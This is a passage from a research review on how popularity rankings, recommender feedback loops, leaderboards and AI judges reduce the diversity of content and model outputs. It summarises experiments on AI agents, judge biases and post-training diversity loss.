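False popularity counts can also influence what people choose. In a follow-up with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' displayed popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though this did not hold for the market as a whole.

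### AI agents that see earlier choices

*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) repeated the Music Lab design with AI agents. Each of 1,000 GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the titles and abstracts of the 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025 and picked any number to read in full. Agents in five communities of 100 chose independently, while agents in five other communities of the same size also saw how many earlier agents in their community had picked each paper.

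| | Independent | Counts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Papers picked per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers picked at least once in a community (average) | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Papers picked at least once across all five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Mean Gini coefficient | 0.753 | 0.844 |

Agents who saw counts picked fewer papers, which by itself could leave more papers unread. Chupilkin therefore drew random samples of the same number of picks from every community. The Gini coefficients stayed almost the same, so the smaller number of picks does not explain the concentration. As in Music Lab, communities with counts also differed more from one another than communities without them, but equalising the number of picks reduced that gap by about 40%.

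The counts mostly reinforced preferences that the agents already shared. The agents were copies of one model, so they started out with much more in common than a crowd of people would. The papers' order of popularity was nearly the same in both conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Every agent picked one particular paper, and 24 of the 114 papers got no picks even from the 500 independent agents.

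A second experiment showed that early luck also mattered. Chupilkin selected 20 papers of middling popularity and set up ten pairs of communities with ten agents each. In one community of each pair, Chupilkin gave a random half of the papers a starting count of five and the rest zero, then reversed the counts in the other community. Agents picked a paper 60% of the time when it started at five and 14% when it started at zero.

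This is strong evidence that arbitrary counts can redirect these agents' attention. The size of the effect is harder to generalise, because five earlier picks is a lot in a community of ten. The difference also combines the boosted papers' gain with any loss for their rivals, since the agents may have taken a count of zero as a bad sign.

### Rewriting documents to suit a ranker

Creators can respond to a ranking by changing their work. Website owners already do this for search engines, and some now do it for AI systems that choose which pages to cite. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated 20 rounds of this:

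1. A language model ranks the 5 to 10 documents that compete for each query. It does this five times in shuffled order, and the program averages the results.
2. A statistical model compares the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as word count, number of paragraphs and density of citations. It selects the five features that best predict success.
3. A second language model rewrites about 29% of the losing documents in each round, to bring those five features closer to the winners' average.
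4. A third language model rates the documents' accuracy, completeness and usefulness every five rounds.

The researchers expected documents to move towards the winners' features, since the program instructed the rewriter to move them that way. They wanted to know whether the documents would also become more alike in meaning, and whether the winning features would still indicate quality. They measured similarity as the average closeness of embeddings for documents that answer the same query, and the "link to quality" as the correlation between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its quality rating.

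| Subject | Similarity, start | Similarity, round 20 | Link to quality, start | Link to quality, round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.731 | 0.720 | 0.110 | 0.063 |
| Video games | 0.334 | 0.348 | 0.129 | 0.062 |
| Books | 0.406 | 0.419 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| Web | 0.513 | 0.517 | 0.202 | 0.095 |
| News | 0.517 | 0.524 | 0.164 | 0.060 |
| Debate | 0.626 | 0.628 | 0.104 | 0.039 |

The documents hardly converged in meaning, and those about retail became slightly less alike. This is weak evidence against homogenisation, because the rewriter had to preserve every factual claim and keep roughly the same length. It could change a document's headings and sentence length but not its subject, whereas real creators can drop an unpopular subject.

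The link to quality fell in all six subjects, but it was weak to begin with and did not fall steadily. For news, it was 0.191 in round 15, higher than at the start. The quality of the documents did not drop much. The largest drop was for books, from 3.02 to 2.84 on a five-point scale, while retail documents improved.

In a control where nobody rewrote the documents, similarity did not change in the two subjects tested. In a second control, the rewriter aimed at randomly chosen features, and the link to quality changed by +0.001 for retail, +0.014 for debate and −0.036 for news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when the rewriter followed the ranking. The ranking therefore probably caused much of the decline, though the debate comparison is less convincing because the link started at only 0.009 in the control. Retail similarity fell by about the same amount with random targets as with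 the ranking, so rewriting, rather than the ranking, seems to have caused that small change.

### Recommenders that learn from clicks

A feed can also learn from clicks on its own recommendations. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop with language models in place of users. In each of 15 cycles, a recommender showed every simulated user five products, the user picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the picks. About 4,900 users chose among office products and 19,400 among toys and games.

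The researchers compared two traditional recommenders, which score every product, with two generative ones. The generative ones recommend an existing product by writing a short code, piece by piece, that identifies it.

By the last cycle for office products, the overlap between two users' lists averaged 0.223 and 0.138 with the traditional recommenders and 0.108 and 0.064 with the generative ones. Overlap is the number of products that appear on both lists divided by the number of different products across the two. Two lists of five products have an overlap of 0.11 (1/9) if they share one product and 0.25 (2/8) if they share two.

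Generative recommenders kept users' lists more distinct from one another but did not prevent concentration. The Gini coefficient of exposure rose with all four recommenders on both sets of products. In one generative recommender, the ten most common opening codes made up 27% of recommendations at the start and 87% at the end. An opening code usually stands for a broad group of products, so the system was sending most users to a few groups while varying the products within them.

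These comparisons are between simulations that were run once per setting and not checked against real shoppers. Yang and colleagues caution against reading the numbers as estimates of how quickly real feeds narrow.

Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, used real browsing data but did not run a feedback loop. He trained a Llama 3 model on about 20 million browsing sessions from the Japanese news service Nikkei Online to write the title of the next article a reader might open. He then prompted it with 193,815 titles. The articles that readers most often opened after these had 101,026 different titles, but the model wrote only 20,689 different titles. It wrote one partly garbled title 25,840 times, for 13% of the prompts.

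Ishihara attributes part of this to memorisation. A popular title appears many times in the training data, so the model memorises it and repeats it in unrelated contexts. The correlations are consistent with this explanation but moderate, at about 0.2 to 0.33. The model always wrote its most probable title, and random sampling would probably have produced more variety.

He then trained a second model on data in which no target title appeared twice. It wrote 39,479 different titles, but they were closer in meaning to one another than the first model's, and the number of exact matches with readers' choices fell from 2,461 to 81. Removing the repeats also removed about 99% of the sessions, so the test cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of having much less data.

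### What deployed platforms show

No study yet measures the diversity of AI images, videos or text on a platform before and after a change to its ranking. The available evidence is about what is popular, so the ranking's own contribution remains uncertain.

For *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition*, Chowdhury and Chang (2026) collected 2,021 Instagram posts of anime-style football videos from April to August 2026. All 100 videos in a random check were AI-generated. The AI tools could imitate any series, but three franchises, *Blue Lock*, *Naruto* and *One Piece*, made up 60% of the references to anime series in the captions. Of the 1,548 videos that the researchers could compare, 772 (half) belonged to groups with shared visual material.

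The researchers found that repeats earned less engagement than the first appearance, after adjusting for account size. Viewers may have tired of the repeats, or the ranking may have shown them to fewer people. In 2024, Instagram announced that it would favour the original when recommending content it identifies as identical. The concentration on three franchises may likewise come from fans' tastes, creators copying successful formats, or the feed.

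Some subjects also get more likes than others on AI image galleries. *Patterns of Creativity* (2024) reports that the ten most popular images on the sharing site Civitai in May 2024 prominently featured fantasy and glamorous women. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an earlier finding that sexual images get more engagement on Civitai than others. Sorting by likes would give such images more exposure, but people would not necessarily build on them, since Artbreeder's users liked and remixed different kinds of images.

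Personal feeds are especially hard to study from outside because they depend on each user's behaviour. Someone who watches AI videos gets more of them than someone who skips them, so no single feed is representative. For this reason, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined search results on TikTok and Instagram instead.

AI search engines also rank sources when they decide what to cite. Alipour, Kargar and Zihayat (2026), in *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search*, asked such systems about 44 blockchain organisations, each with a public leaderboard of people who post about it on X. People in the top ten had a larger average share of citations than those in the bottom half, by 4.3 percentage points with Grok and 4.8 with Perplexity. People who already have attention therefore get more of it from these systems, though popularity itself may not be the cause, since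 prominent people may also write more useful posts.

### Leaderboards as selection among models

Public leaderboards apply the same feedback loop to whole models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Developers want to rank high, so voters' tastes can influence which version of a model a company releases.

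Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. The site allowed some companies to do this and publish only the best result. If all 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the variants' true level by luck alone.

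Developers can also train on the site's data. In the researchers' test, raising the share of such data in training from 0% to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Access was uneven, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data. The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They measured performance, not variety, so they did not test whether competing for the same votes makes different companies' models more alike, though this is plausible.

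Models could converge in their formatting. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a similar contest with human voters, models with longer typical answers tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.78 across ten models). Lists and bold text also helped. Adjusting for style shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 365 to 208 points. A leaderboard that makes this adjustment gives developers less reason to add lists and bold text to every answer.

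A leaderboard could also give each model a probability instead of naming a single winner. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that sets these probabilities so that, when a model is drawn according to them, no rival beats it more than half the time. Near-copies of a model share its probability without reducing any other model's, so submitting 27 variants would bring no extra weight.

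This rule still selects a single model if that model beats every other in the pooled votes. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models. English-speaking users prefer model 1 to each of the others 80% of the time. Spanish-speaking users have circular preferences. They prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1, each 80% of the time. If English speakers are the majority, the rule always picks model 1, even though Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1 80% of the time.

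Their "robust" version maximises the lowest win rate across groups. In this example, it would use model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third, which guarantees a win rate of at least 40% in both groups instead of 20%. With real votes grouped by language, the pooled rule kept only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust version kept four models, though these may still give similar answers.

### What other ranking rules keep and remove

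The earlier example of 60 people who want landscapes, 35 who want faces and 5 who want insects also shows how the alternatives differ. Suppose they all visit one gallery, and half of each group also likes cats. A landscape then gets 60 likes, a cat 50, a face 35 and an insect 5. The gallery has plenty of each kind, and its front page has room for ten pictures.

| Rule | What the front page holds | What it leaves out |
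|---|---|---|
| Most likes | 10 landscapes | Every other kind |
| Two random places | 8 landscapes and 2 images drawn from the whole gallery | Two popular landscapes |
| At most three of a kind | 3 landscapes, 3 cats, 3 faces, 1 insect | Further landscapes, however popular |
| Personalised | Each visitor's favourite kind | Everything else, for that visitor |
| Bridging | 10 cats | Each group's favourite |

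**Random places** give every image some chance of being seen, including new ones that nobody has rated, but they help less in larger galleries. If a gallery has 1,000 images and 10,000 views a day, reserving 10% of views gives each image an average of one view a day. With a million images, the same views would reach at most one image in a thousand each day. Visible counts can also reduce the benefit, since they increased inequality in Music Lab even when the songs were in random order. A site could hide the counts on images it shows at random.

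**Diversity-aware re-ranking** keeps good items of different kinds and removes near-duplicates. A common version fills the places one at a time and gives each remaining item the score

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already chosen

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts. Suppose a castle is in first place and λ is 0.7. Another castle with relevance 0.88 and similarity 0.9 scores 0.35, while a jellyfish with relevance 0.70 and similarity 0.1 scores 0.46 and takes second place. The rule protects only differences that the similarity measure detects. A page of castles, jellyfish and trains could still show them all in the same glossy style.

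**Personalised feeds**, like personal reward models, increase variety across the audience but may reduce it for each person. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which people's clicks on news updated the ranking. One version ranked by clicks and showed everyone the same order. The other was personalised and also gave heavy weight to passages that users highlighted. In the personalised version, clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side rose by about 20%, while clicks on centrist news fell by 15–20%. The experiment changed personalisation and the weight on highlights together, so personalisation alone may have had a smaller effect.

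**Bridging-based ranking** rewards agreement between groups that usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users add context to misleading posts and others rate whether a note is helpful. Since July 2025, people have also been able to submit notes written by AI, so the system now selects among AI outputs too. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains the core formula, which predicts each rating as

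overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system estimates all of these numbers from the ratings. If mainly one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for much of that approval and the note's helpfulness score stays low. To appear publicly, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some further checks. The rule thus selects notes that both sides find useful over those that only one side values, much as filtering by a company and then by the public can favour a compromise over either side's favourite.

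It also removes notes that few people have rated, because its fitting method treats each note as if it began with about nine extra ratings of zero. After the adjustments for raters and viewpoints, a note with nine real ratings must average 0.80 to pass, while one with 90 needs only 0.44. X publishes about 9% of notes, and Meta reports 6% for its version. Among 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only on the helpfulness score, 34% would have passed with enough further ratings of the same quality.

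Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong as that of several already published notes, on eight measures that cover both sides. When he replayed past ratings from X, this rule added 35,945 notes, and a separate group of raters judged them about as helpful as those that only X's rule published. The proposed rule would still require support across groups.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested related rules on real feeds. A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some rankings promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, or posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Another added news from varied sources. Together, the five alternatives reduced an index of hostility between party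 supporters by 0.03 standard deviations. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X, so people would not necessarily use a platform much less if it adopted such a ranking.

The main outcomes were attitudes, experiences and time online, not the diversity of posts. Bridging also suits factual notes better than art. A correction that both sides accept is probably more useful than a partisan one, but a gallery of images that everyone finds acceptable may not include anyone's favourite.

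## When AI models do the choosing

Paying people to compare answers is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model instead. For example, GPT-4 rated the answers in the UltraFeedback dataset, and GPT-4o picked the winners in Zhang and colleagues' training tests. An AI judge can examine every candidate, but a single model then replaces many people with different tastes. The effect on variety depends on which answers the judge rates highly and how many people rely on the same judge.

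### Picbreeder with AI users

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder, the site where people bred pictures by choosing among mutated images (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). They replaced the people with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, and kept the original design for the networks that draw the pictures and the rules for mutating them. These agents got a description of the site but no goal. Sessions worked much as they had for people, but each agent saw 100 images from the archive before it chose one to breed from or started from scratch, and it published one image after 20 generations.

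After every five publications, a fresh copy of the model rated a sample of the archive from 1 to 5. The researchers fixed the session length because agents that could choose when to publish did so almost immediately. The main runs used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each setting for 2,000 sessions, which produced 2,000 images, and repeated it with six random seeds.

They measured variety as coverage, which here is a distance rather than a count of categories. A program converts every image into an embedding, selects 100 images that lie far apart, and finds the smallest radius at which spheres around those 100 contain all the rest. A larger radius means a more spread-out archive. Visual coverage uses embeddings of the images, and semantic coverage uses embeddings of one-sentence captions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. Tree balance is low when most images descend from a few ancestors.

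| Who chose | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent, default settings | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| People on the original site | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

By these measures, the default agent's archive was hardly more varied than one made by random choice, but its pictures were more recognisable. The archive scored 0.087 for how closely it matched 1,824 common nouns, compared with 0.080 for random choice and 0.089 for people.

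The low tree balance reflects the agents' repeated branching from a few favourite images. They also started afresh less often than people did. As a result, an archive could contain dozens of slight variations on one fox or fishbone shape. People also made bigger changes from one published image to the next. One human line of published images went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. An AI line that also ended in a car went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

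The site's layout may have reinforced these favourites. Of the 100 images an agent saw before branching, 60 were there because earlier agents had rated them highly or branched from them often. But the original site also showed people top-rated and most-branched images, so the layout alone does not explain why the agents' archives were narrower.

The comparison is also between a crowd and a single model, and it includes only one human archive. A different model might choose differently, though a newer one would not necessarily choose more widely. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it focused more narrowly on perfecting particular forms, while smaller models drifted towards visual noise.

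### Random actions, memory and personalities

Earle and colleagues then tried three ways to make the agents explore more. They changed one setting at a time and left the others at their defaults:

| Change | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of actions random | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| 75% of actions random | 0.639 | 0.706 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Memory of 10 steps | 0.512 | 0.661 |
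| Memory of the whole session | 0.595 | 0.697 |
| 10 personalities | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| 100 personalities | 0.659 | 0.710 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |

In the first test, a program sometimes replaced the agent's choice with a random one, such as a random parent or a new mutation strength. With 25% random actions, the archive became more varied and its pictures stayed about as recognisable. With 75%, the noun score fell to 0.084. Tree balance never rose above 0.303, because the model still chose which published images to branch from. Random actions within a session made the images look more varied, but most still came from the same few ancestors.

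Giving agents more memory did not steadily increase variety. By default, an agent could see its current step and the one before. Agents that could not see the previous step often published duplicates. When agents could see ten steps, several runs filled up with near-photographic pictures of soda cans seen from above. Variety recovered when agents could see the whole session, but those agents also had to explain how their published image differed from the archive. That instruction, rather than the longer memory, may explain the recovery.

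For the third test, Gemini 3 Pro wrote up to 1,000 personality traits, and each session's agent received one at random. With ten traits, agents tended to stay in separate parts of the archive. One of them, told it was "searching for the dry red color of terracotta clay", published a long series of almost identical red squares. With 1,000 traits and 2,000 sessions, each trait came up about twice. Earle and colleagues suggest that an agent would then rarely find its own kind of image among the 100 offered to it and would have to build on something unfamiliar. They have not yet checked whether this happened.

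### When noise counts as variety

The archive with 1,000 personalities had slightly higher semantic coverage than the human one (0.734 versus 0.730). But 10–20% of the images in the many-personality archives were busy, mostly grey patterns that a person could not interpret. These patterns hardly appeared under the other settings.

This casts doubt on the metric, because Gemini has to write a caption even for an image that depicts nothing. It might describe one such pattern as woven cloth and a very similar one as a city seen from above. The two captions lie far apart, so the archive appears to cover more subjects. A person would see the same kind of noise twice. The radius also has to reach the most distant caption, so a minority of strange images can raise the whole archive's score.

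Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the images and wrote the captions. Over 20 generations, an agent may breed a pattern that the model interprets as matching the agent's personality but that means nothing to people. Earle and colleagues compare these patterns to adversarial images, which cause a model to detect things that are not there. They propose captioning each image several times to check whether the description stays the same.

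Visual coverage, which does not depend on captions, also rose, to 0.665. This measure has its own weakness, though, because random choice scored about the same on it as the default agent. The personalities widened what the agents chose, but the scores do not show that the result was as meaningfully varied as the human archive, and people would have to look at the images to find out whether it was.

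### Do AI judges prefer predictable text?

Human raters tend to favour familiar text, and AI judges may do so more strongly. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' verdicts with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. The researchers use this difference of 52 percentage points as their measure of GPT-4's bias towards its own answers.

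That figure may overstate the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so some of the votes for a rival were probably mistakes or near-ties, and an unbiased judge would disagree with many of those.

Wataoka and colleagues then examined perplexity, which is lower for text that a model finds more predictable, as a possible cause. Most of the models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers, and several did so more strongly than people did. For most models, whether the judge had written the answer itself made little difference. A judge may therefore prefer its own writing because that writing is familiar. They could not include GPT-4 in this part of the study because its perplexity values were not available.

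Later work suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a modest correlation, about −0.3 to −0.4, between perplexity and a judge's preferences. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones when perplexity was equal. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own code when the researchers compared only the most predictable outputs, with a bias ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no bias. The ratio was just 1.03 on health questions, but reached 1.88 for code that the judge recognised as its own.

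A study of stories shows how an AI judge could affect variety. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models, then had people and a language model rate them without knowing who wrote what. Human raters scored the two groups similarly for creativity, giving the human stories 3.16 out of 5 and the AI stories 3.27. The AI judge gave the human stories 4.90 and every AI story a 5. It scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities, and on six of them it gave every AI story full marks.

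If a magazine used this judge to choose from a mix of human and AI stories, AI stories would tend to displace human ones. If all the stories came from AI, the judge could not rank them for creativity, and some other rule would have to break the ties. The judge's ratings of surprise in the human stories barely correlated with people's ratings (0.01), so a writer whose strength is surprise would gain little from being judged this way.

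### Does training narrow the judge as well as the writer?

The training that turns a language model into a chatbot often makes its writing more predictable. It could also teach the model to favor predictable writing when judging. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this with two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of their training. The models wrote 1,389 very short stories for ten prompts, and each family judged pairs of stories written by the other.

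Training made the models' stories more predictable but hardly changed their preferences as judges. Measured by a model from the other family, surprisal per token was 7–9% lower for stories from the trained OLMo-2 models than for those from the untrained one, and 24–25% lower for Zephyr. When the judges were asked which story was better, training did not increase any judge's preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point. The true shift could be larger because of random error, but it is probably no more than about five points, even for pairs that differed a great deal.

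OLMo-2 slightly preferred predictable stories even before this training, so not every judge was neutral. The result is also limited to small models, and the two stories in a pair always came from different training stages, so an apparent preference for unpredictable writing could be a preference for a later stage's style. The result is still evidence against assuming that a model whose writing has become less varied must also have narrower preferences.

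Training also left judges unable to reliably distinguish a story from the same words in random order when asked which was more creative. One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Some judges also became more likely to pick the longer story or the one in a particular position. Favoring longer stories could make the selected stories more alike, while favoring a position mostly adds noise if the order is random.

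### Typical pictures score higher

Programs that score images have a related bias. Suppose a user requests a picture of an animal beside a pond, with one small branch behind it. One picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while another shows a cat and the wrong number of branches. The cockroach picture fits the request better, but a cat is a more typical animal.

Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, built 45,400 such pairs, in which the less typical picture is correct and the more typical one gets a single detail wrong. Some pairs contrast animals or objects, such as a penguin and a robin. Others contrast people who fit or don't fit a social stereotype. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct picture, on 900 pairs that people also judged:

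| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |

CLIPScore measures how closely the embeddings of an image and a text match. Falahati and colleagues used reward models, including PickScore and ImageReward, in place of human curators in their retraining loops.

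A judge that missed the wrong detail and didn't favour typical pictures would be right about half the time. CLIPScore and PickScore were right much less often, so they probably favour typical pictures. The scores near 50% are harder to interpret, because GPT-5 may have missed the detail or given both pictures the same score, which the test counts as a mistake. Picture quality is unlikely to explain the results, since two automatic measures of it were almost equal for the correct and incorrect pictures.

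Roy and colleagues reduced the problem by training their own scorer on similar pairs. The scorer was right at least 91% of the time in each group, though that doesn't show how well it would work on ordinary requests.

They did not measure how varied a collection was after these programs had filtered it. But developers use such scores to choose training images. A filter that prefers cats to cockroaches would remove unusual animals even when the request did not specify an animal, so the next model would be trained on fewer of them.

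### One judge for many people

A shared judge can reduce variety even if its taste is no narrower than an ordinary person's. Suppose 100 editors each have a ghost story and a sea story of equal quality and can publish only one. If 60 editors prefer the ghost story and 40 prefer the sea story, readers get both kinds. If all 100 use the same model to choose, and it slightly favors ghost stories, readers get 100 ghost stories. In their review of creativity in hybrid societies, Youngblood and colleagues write that people's selections become correlated when many of them use one model to propose and rank ideas.

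Hiring offers a way to measure the effect, because an applicant rejected by one employer can still try another. Suppose 20 firms each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms rank people independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) get no interview. If all 20 use the same model's ranking, 75% get no interview.

Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated this market in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using real résumés and 20 models from five companies. When each of 20 firms picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. Some of these people were probably unsuited to the job, so agreement about them is not a fault. But the models also made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer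 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if their errors had been random. The errors of more accurate models matched more often.

Post-training seems to increase this agreement. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models from different companies to choose between pairs of invented applicants, before and after post-training. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the new agreement to the models matching skills to jobs better, which employers want. But post-training also made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten showed this shift.

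A panel of AI judges is less independent than its size suggests. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes a test by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Because their errors overlapped, the nine gave about as much information as two independent judges would. The figure could differ for questions of taste, which have no correct answer to measure errors against.

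Most evidence on people who use a shared AI evaluator comes from board games. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. The players improved individually but converged on similar openings. AI may not be the only cause of such convergence. Youngblood and colleagues report that the variety of openings in Go peaked in the early 1980s and was falling before strong AI arrived, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones.

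One way to make a shared judge less uniform is to give each user's copy a different taste, as Earle and colleagues did with personalities. Their results suggest that this can work for pictures, but that someone needs to check what the copies choose.

### Where a person helps most in an automated chain

When AI does most of the work, one person could still add variety, depending on their task. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided short-story writing into six steps: plan, write, review, revise, review again and revise again. For some stories, people did every step. For others, the language model GPT-4 Turbo did every step, or a person took one role and the model did the rest. The study had 333 participants and produced 427 story versions.

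The researchers measured diversity as the average distance between embeddings of stories written for the same prompt. Across all versions, it was 0.53 for the all-human chains and 0.19 for the all-AI ones. The final stories from the mixed chains fell in between:

| The person's role | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Revise the text | 0.401 |
| Plan the story | 0.358 |
| Write the first draft | 0.278 |
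| Review the text | 0.214 |

Chains with a human reviewer were no more varied than all-AI chains at any stage. Reviewers could only give advice, and the AI reviser often ignored it. Human revisers could change the story directly, and no AI rewrote it after their final turn. They also took part twice in each chain, while planners and writers took part once. But reviewers also took part twice, and they added almost no variety.

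Stories that started from a human plan and stories that started from a human draft were similarly diverse in their first versions. After two rounds of AI revision, diversity had fallen by 0.04 with the human plan and by 0.076 with the human draft. AI revisers mostly reworded a story and kept its events, so the ideas in a plan could survive even when the wording became more uniform. People in the all-human chains were more likely to remove events or change the role those events played in the story.

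More variety may come with lower creativity ratings. Independent raters gave the all-AI stories an average creativity score of 5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for the all-human ones. Final stories with a human reviser scored 4.54 and those with a human reviewer 5.33, though the differences among the mixed chains could be due to chance. Li and colleagues recommend human planning as the best compromise. That advice may not apply to newer models, which might follow a reviewer's suggestions more closely than GPT-4 Turbo did.

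Reviewing a story is not the same as selecting one, because the reviewer never chooses between versions. Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, tested selection more directly. Chains of up to 15 steps tried to reproduce a picture of an animal through computer code. At each step, a selector kept either the new version or the previous one, an instructor described what to change, and GPT-5 wrote the code. People or GPT-5 could take either role. Other people then rated how closely the pictures matched the target, and these are the averages for the last three steps:

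| Instructor | Selector | Likeness to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 2.70 |
| Person | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5 | Person | 2.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.68 |

When a person gave the instructions, replacing the human selector with GPT-5 did no measurable harm, but replacing the human instructor did. Selection still mattered, because likeness fell to 2.26 when people gave instructions but every new version was accepted. A human selector also improved the results when GPT-5 gave the instructions. Youngblood and colleagues conclude from these chains that people contribute more by generating than by evaluating. But Hu and colleagues measured likeness to a fixed target, and a perfect score would make every picture of the same animal identical, so their result is not direct evidence about diversity.

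In the writing study, a human plan added far more variety than human feedback did, which suggests that instructing increases diversity more. The Picbreeder results seem to conflict with this. Picbreeder users never gave instructions, yet the archive they selected was more varied than the one the default AI agent selected from the same kind of mutations.

The two results are compatible if the source of the options matters. Picbreeder's mutations are random and don't favour any subject, so the variety of the archive depends heavily on who picks. A language model keeps producing the same few plots, and someone who only chooses among its drafts may find the same plot in all of them. To test this, researchers could ask one group to choose from five AI plans and another to write its own, then compare the finished stories.

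## How much narrowing occurs without human selection

Some of the narrowing described so far may come from the models and their training data, regardless of who selects the outputs. Researchers can find out how much by measuring variety when no human does the selecting.

Some variety is missing even before post-training, when no one has yet rated the model's answers. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut off human short stories partway and had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them. Human writers tend to stay on one subject for a while and then jump to another. On 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, the size of these jumps varied 8% less in the base model's continuations than in the human endings. The gap was 15% after supervised fine-tuning and 22% by the end of training. These figures measure variety within each story, not between stories.

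### Which training stage removes the variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced three training paths from the same base model, the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Olmo 3. The Think path begins with fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other AI models, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The Instruct path starts from the fine-tuned Think model and adds about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by its own DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero path applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

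The researchers tested 13 models on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt. They measured variety in vocabulary, in meaning (by embedding distance) and in logic (whether answers contradict one another), and estimated how many distinct answers each set contained. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning was left after each stage, averaged over the tasks:

| Path | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
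|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in fine-tuning. Instruct's fine-tuning restored some of it, but DPO then removed nearly all of that gain. By the end, 16 answers from either model contained about 1.8 distinct ones, compared with 3.4 for the base model. Think's stories were much more similar to each other in meaning than the base model's, even though their vocabulary was more varied.

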